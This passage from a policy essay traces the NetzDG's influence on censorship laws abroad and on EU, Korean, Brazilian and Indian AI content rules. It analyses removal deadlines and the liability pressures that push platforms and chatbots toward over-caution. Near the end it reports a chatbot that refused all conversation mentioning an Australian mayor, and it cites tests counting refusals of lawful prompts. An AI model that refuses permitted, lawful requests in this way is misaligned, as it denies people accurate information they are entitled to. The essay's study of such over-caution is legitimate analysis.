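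The critics have a good answer. A government that wants to censor needs an excuse more than it needs a law to copy, and the excuse works even if it is inaccurate. Before the Russian bill appeared, Techdirt warned that autocrats would claim to be doing exactly what Germany does. Kettemann calls the German law a "fig leaf" for states that adopt the template without its legal protections. EFF accepts that these governments were hostile to free speech long before the NetzDG, but still holds that the law gives them legitimacy. Some evidence suggests that governments value such cover. When critics attacked the March 2019 laws, the Kremlin replied that European countries also regulate false news harshly. In a memo written for businesses rather than campaigners, Kesarev observes that sponsors of the local-office law kept citing foreign practice, which provided "cover for political reasons".

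It is much harder to show that the cover changed what governments did. The evidence would be a law that failed, or that a government did not dare to propose, until Germany had set the example. The Justitia reports identify no such law. Governments can also cite other democracies. Kyrgyzstan's government named France and Britain as well as Germany, and the Russian sponsors in 2021 could point to the EU's draft DSA and to American action against TikTok. Some of these examples, including the French one, were themselves partly influenced by Germany, so the NetzDG may have indirectly given governments more excuses. According to Kettemann, German lawmakers reply that they can't be responsible for what other states do.

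Later scholarship has not settled whether Turkey or Venezuela would have legislated without NetzDG. In *Militant Moralism*, Donaldson (2024) writes about the "hegemonic consequences" of German content moderation, but his stated purpose is to make scholars consider how Germany's idea of itself shapes its policy. *The End of the Open Internet* describes influence in the opposite direction, with democracies now importing the policies of authoritarian states.

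One authoritarian government copied much of NetzDG's design into a bill, and at least four others cited the law. The German example probably made their laws easier to defend, but nobody has shown that it caused them.

### France and Malaysia

Two of the laws on Justitia's list did not last. One was from France, a democracy that openly followed Germany. The preface to the French bill of March 2019 cited the NetzDG, and that July the lower house voted to give networks 24 hours to remove "obviously hateful" content or risk fines of more than a million dollars. In June 2020 the Constitutional Council struck down most of the law as a disproportionate restriction of free speech. The Council objected that companies had to assess content without a judge's involvement, in very little time and under threat of heavy penalties, and concluded that they would be inclined to remove whatever anyone flagged.

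This is the critics' argument about over-removal, and the Council accepted it based on the incentives the law created, without waiting for data on deleted posts. Its reasoning would not fully apply to the NetzDG, because the German law allowed more time for hard cases and punished faulty procedures rather than single mistakes. But companies in Germany also made the first decision without a judge.

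Malaysia repealed its Anti Fake News Act after voters changed the government. Parliament had passed the act in April 2018, and before the month ended a court had convicted a man for claiming in a YouTube video that the police took 50 minutes to respond to a shooting. The police said they took eight. After the election, the new majority tried to repeal the law, but the opposition-led senate blocked it. The lower house voted for repeal a second time in October 2019, after which the senate could no longer block it, and the repeal was completed that December.

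## How the German precedent is used in the debate on AI content rules

The warning's last claim is that democracies will write AI rules that suppress lawful speech and give other governments a model for censorship. People who make this claim now rarely mention the NetzDG, though their argument still resembles the one in the Justitia reports.

### Who names the German law

*"That Violates My Policies"* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), published by The Future of Free Speech in October 2025, compares AI rules in six jurisdictions and tests eight AI models. Its chapter on the EU does not mention the NetzDG, although Mchangama co-wrote both that chapter and the two Justitia reports. The chapter refers only to a "comparable pattern" with social media and cites a 2018 warning by David Kaye, the UN rapporteur who had objected to the German draft. Kaye warned against making companies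 restrict content under vague or complex legal standards, without prior court involvement and with heavy penalties for failure. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues write that some rules on generative AI arguably do this.

Two months later, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) again left the NetzDG out of *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*. They describe China as the country exporting its rules. It published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and proposed a new international organisation for AI, while democracies failed to offer an alternative built on free expression. In June 2026 Mchangama wrote in *The End of the Open Internet* that open societies "are importing the policies of authoritarian regimes".

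In 2019, Mchangama described influence spreading abroad from Germany, but by 2026 he described it reaching Europe from authoritarian states. The two accounts can each be true, but of different laws. The later account doesn't depend on the NetzDG, so doubts about whether Russia or Turkey copied Germany barely weaken it.

Direct citations of the NetzDG in the AI debate appear to be rare. HumanXAI's *Germany's NetzDG* (2026), published on a small website, draws lessons for AI from the law and treats it as a partial success rather than a warning. HumanXAI credits the law with reducing toxic posts and links it to a fall in hate crimes. Its main criticism is that the law leaves alone the platform features that amplify hateful content.

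### The case against "systemic risk"

The critics' best argument concerns two EU laws that are broader than the NetzDG, the AI Act and the DSA. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole". The DSA places a similar duty on the largest platforms and search engines. A voluntary code for applying the AI Act, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, lists "hateful", "radicalizing" and "false" content among the risks that developers should consider.

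A reviewer who checked the comment about the Leipzig baker could compare it with a list of about twenty offences, but a developer deciding whether a chatbot may write an angry speech against immigration has no such list. The speech may be lawful and still look "radicalizing" to a regulator, while refusing to write it leaves the company with one dissatisfied user. The incentive to delete too much that critics saw in the NetzDG could be stronger here because the duty isn't limited to illegal material.

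The same vagueness would make the duty easy to abuse abroad. The Russian deputies who adapted the NetzDG in 2017 left out its fixed list of offences. A government that copied a duty to protect "society as a whole" would not need to make such a change, because the duty has no list of offences.

Some officials have already read these duties broadly. In 2024 Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, warned Elon Musk about "harmful content" before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, and reminded the platform of its duties under the DSA. Poland's government asked the European Commission to investigate Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, after it insulted Polish politicians and produced antisemitic remarks.

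There is much less evidence that the duties have made AI companies more cautious. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues write that the self-censorship seen on social media "appears to be repeating itself" with AI. For social media they cite The Future of Free Speech's study of deleted comments, which could not establish who had deleted them. For AI they cite the group's earlier tests of chatbots. In their newest test, however, they gave each of the eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts and found that outright refusals had declined since 2024 and become rare. The model from Mistral, a French company, was among the most open. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied only since August 2025, so the full effect may come later, but companies had known for more than a year that the duties were coming, and their models still became more willing to answer.

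The duty could also protect speech. Freedom of expression is a fundamental right, so a regulator could treat a chatbot's refusal to answer lawful political questions as a risk too. The NetzDG set no fines for removing lawful posts. No one knows yet whether any regulator will use the power this way.

In its own ranking of how well jurisdictions protect speech in AI, the group scores the EU at 91.3 percent, just behind the United States at 93.8 percent and far ahead of China at 12 percent. The critics worry more about what European rules may lead to than about their effect so far.

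### What South Korea and Brazil borrowed

There is decent evidence that other countries have borrowed from the EU's AI law. South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the summary of *"That Violates My Policies"* describes it as modelled on the EU's. Kyung Sin Park, who wrote the chapter on Korea, finds that the act, like the EU's, sorts AI systems by their potential impact and makes an exception for national defence.

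Park also reports the objection that the resemblance is superficial. The Korean act doesn't ban any use of AI outright. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than 30,000 dollars, whereas fines under the EU's act can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Park's own worries about speech mostly concern labels and the science ministry, which can, without going to court first, order a business to stop breaking the rules.

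Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate has approved, is "heavily inspired" by the European approach, according to Carlos Affonso Souza, who wrote the chapter on Brazil. It adds a set of rights for people affected by AI. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama object that the bill's requirements for high-risk systems are as vague as the EU's and may lead companies to restrict more than they must. A larger recent change to Brazil's rules on online speech came from its own Supreme Court, which in June 2025 partly struck down a provision that had protected platforms from liability for users' posts unless they ignored a judge's order to remove them.

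These two cases are better evidence of influence than most entries on Justitia's list, because the laws match in structure as well as theme. But both countries are democracies, and they mainly took from the EU a way of classifying AI systems by risk. China can't have learned its censorship of AI from the EU's AI Act, because its rules for generative AI, which require providers to uphold "core socialist values", took effect in August 2023, before the EU adopted the act.

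### The defence of European rules

Defenders of European regulation reply that a rule is not censorship when legislators adopt it openly and independent courts can strike it down. The French case supports them, since the Constitutional Council annulled most of the law modelled on the NetzDG before it could do much harm. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama report that a US federal judge likewise struck down an AI rule, California's restrictions on political deepfakes, for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

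Courts are less useful to someone who has had a single post removed or a request refused by a chatbot. Few people will sue over either, and a judgment that restores an election video is too late if it comes a year after the vote. The defenders' argument therefore works better against the charge of state censorship than against that of over-removal.

Their second argument is that other states will choose some model anyway, and that Europe's is better than the alternatives. Ogaki's *German Content Moderation and Platform Liability Policies* (2024) presents German and EU regulation as a middle way between Chinese monitoring and the American preference for individual freedom. Ogaki also praises German policy as a worldwide blueprint, which is much the same observation that Justitia made as an accusation.

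*The internet is breaking up*, an essay in the journal Internet Policy Review, applies the argument to internet infrastructure. It recommends DNS4EU, a European service for looking up web addresses, which could block access in Europe to sites that are unlawful there. Countries in the Global South that now rely on American or Chinese services could adopt it and align with European legal standards.

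This proposal shows how much the second argument depends on the first. A service that makes unlawful sites unreachable is a tool for blocking websites. It may be acceptable where independent courts decide what is unlawful, but if a ministry decides, it would work much like the blacklist Russia created in 2012. A country can install the technology in months, but doing so doesn't give it independent courts.

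Critics and defenders of the NetzDG disagree less about the law itself than their language suggests. Mchangama proposes that governments use existing laws on fraud, incitement and the exploitation of children instead of creating "a new censorship infrastructure", and support fact-checking by users and more open platform design. The German ministry also described the NetzDG as a way to enforce existing law. The two sides disagree about the means, especially deadlines and penalties that make companies decide quickly.

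### India's three-hour deadline

India now applies a removal deadline to AI content. Justitia's first report listed the country because of a 2018 draft that would have given platforms 24 hours to remove content. The draft did not cite Germany. The rules that India adopted in 2021 generally allowed 36 hours after an order from a court or a government agency. In February 2026 the government cut this to three hours and extended the rules to synthetic media. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* gives the current time limits.

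| What starts the clock | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| An order from a court or an authorised government officer | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or morphed images | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints asking for removal of prohibited content | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 7 days |

Suppose a comedian in Pune uses AI to make a realistic video of a minister dancing on a collapsed bridge. The AI tool must embed a permanent marker in the file that identifies the video's origin. When she uploads the video, a platform with more than five million registered users in India must ask her whether it is synthetic, check her answer with software, and add a visible label. She answers truthfully, and the platform labels the video.

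An official then decides that the video threatens public order. Hairsine (2026) reports in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* that Indian authorities can order the removal of content they consider illegal under any of the country's laws. The officer must give reasons. Gaikwad and Mishra (2026) explain in *Three Hours To Comply* that the officer must also hold at least the rank of joint secretary, a senior civil service post. No judge has to see the video first. The platform has three hours to take the video down, even though it is labeled. If the minister complains directly that the video impersonates him, the limit is two hours.

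A platform that refuses to remove the video risks losing its "safe harbour", India's protection from liability for users' posts, and might then have to answer in court for the video itself. The 2026 rules state that removing content in compliance with them doesn't endanger the safe harbour, so the platform loses nothing if it obeys an order that was wrong. The NetzDG similarly set fines for failing to remove unlawful posts but none for removing lawful ones.

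Under the NetzDG, the social network judged each complaint, whereas under India's three-hour rule an official decides and the platform carries out the decision. India's procedure is closer to the one in Russia's March 2019 laws than to the NetzDG's.

People soon complained that lawful speech was disappearing. In November 2026 the Delhi High Court took up a petition from the legal news service LiveLaw, which had found two of its Instagram videos about Supreme Court hearings unavailable in India. The petition also challenges mandatory automated blocking (LiveLaw, 2026). Six days later an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing sued two ministries and Meta. Sinha (2026) describes the suit in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* and reports that India's automated takedown mandate has led to a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms.

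The court has yet to decide these allegations, but they concern court reporting and opposition politics, the kinds of speech that critics of the NetzDG feared for. Courts may not settle such disputes quickly. Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* that in September 2026 the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned challenges by the comedian Kunal Kamra and a senior lawyer to Sahyog, the portal through which officials send removal orders.

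India's rules are weak evidence of German influence. The 2018 draft appeared a year after the NetzDG and had the same 24-hour figure, which is consistent with borrowing but doesn't establish it. The main parts of the Indian system predate the NetzDG. The safe harbour and the government's power to block content come from the Information Technology Act of 2000, and the Supreme Court upheld the blocking power, with procedural safeguards, in 2015. Vikaspedia's summary of the 2026 rules cites no foreign law. India does show that an existing deadline can become much shorter and extend to new kinds of content without any appeal to Germany.

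### Deadlines, labels and chatbot answers

AI content rules most resemble the NetzDG in their removal deadlines, and India's two-hour rule is a closer match than its three-hour one. Under both the NetzDG and the two-hour rule, a user complains, the platform decides, and deleting is safer for the platform than waiting. The Indian rule is much stricter because it allows no extra days for hard cases. Whether a video is fake and whether the person in it consented are questions of fact. The uploader may be best placed to answer them, but a platform can rarely get their answers in two hours.

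The subject matter is narrower, though. Few people defend sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that governments may criminalise them if the wording excludes satire and consensual uses. The risk of over-removal is greater for "impersonation", which could describe any good parody of a politician. A law can also set a deadline while leaving the first decision to a judge rather than a company. A French law of 2018 lets judges order the removal of false news within 48 hours during election campaigns, though Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues criticise it too, because false news is hard to define.

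The NetzDG is a poor precedent for labelling rules. If a platform wrongly labels a real video as synthetic, the video loses credibility but people can still watch it. The AI Act relaxes its labelling duties for satire and art, so that the notice doesn't spoil the work. Park objects to the Korean labels as compelled speech, because a journalist who used an AI assistant to polish an article would have to disclose it. That objection is serious, but it is a separate problem from over-removal. The two problems arise together only where the platform is penalised for a missing label. In India, a platform that can't tell whether a video is synthetic may prefer to block the upload.

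The NetzDG is also a poor guide to rules on AI output, because it dealt with posts written by users. In 2026 a court in Munich ruled that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above search results, are Google's own statements. Techdirt calls the judgment ground-breaking and notes that courts have decided few such cases. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had earlier held that a search company could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them.

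Suppose an AI Overview falsely states that the Leipzig baker sells spoiled meat. If a user had posted the claim, the platform would be protected from liability until it learned of the post. If the claim is Google's own statement, that protection doesn't apply, and Google can be liable before anyone complains. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that AI-generated text was highly unlikely to qualify for the DSA's version of the protection.

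The pressure to be cautious may therefore be greater than under the NetzDG, and it comes from ordinary defamation law, without any AI statute. For example, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT made false statements about him. The chatbot later broke off conversations when his name came up, apparently because OpenAI had blocked it. That also prevented people from asking accurate questions about an elected official.

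Over-caution in chatbots is easier to measure than wrongful deletion under the NetzDG. Researchers never had access to a proper sample of the posts that networks removed in Germany, but anyone can ask a chatbot the same lawful questions before and after a new rule and count the refusals.
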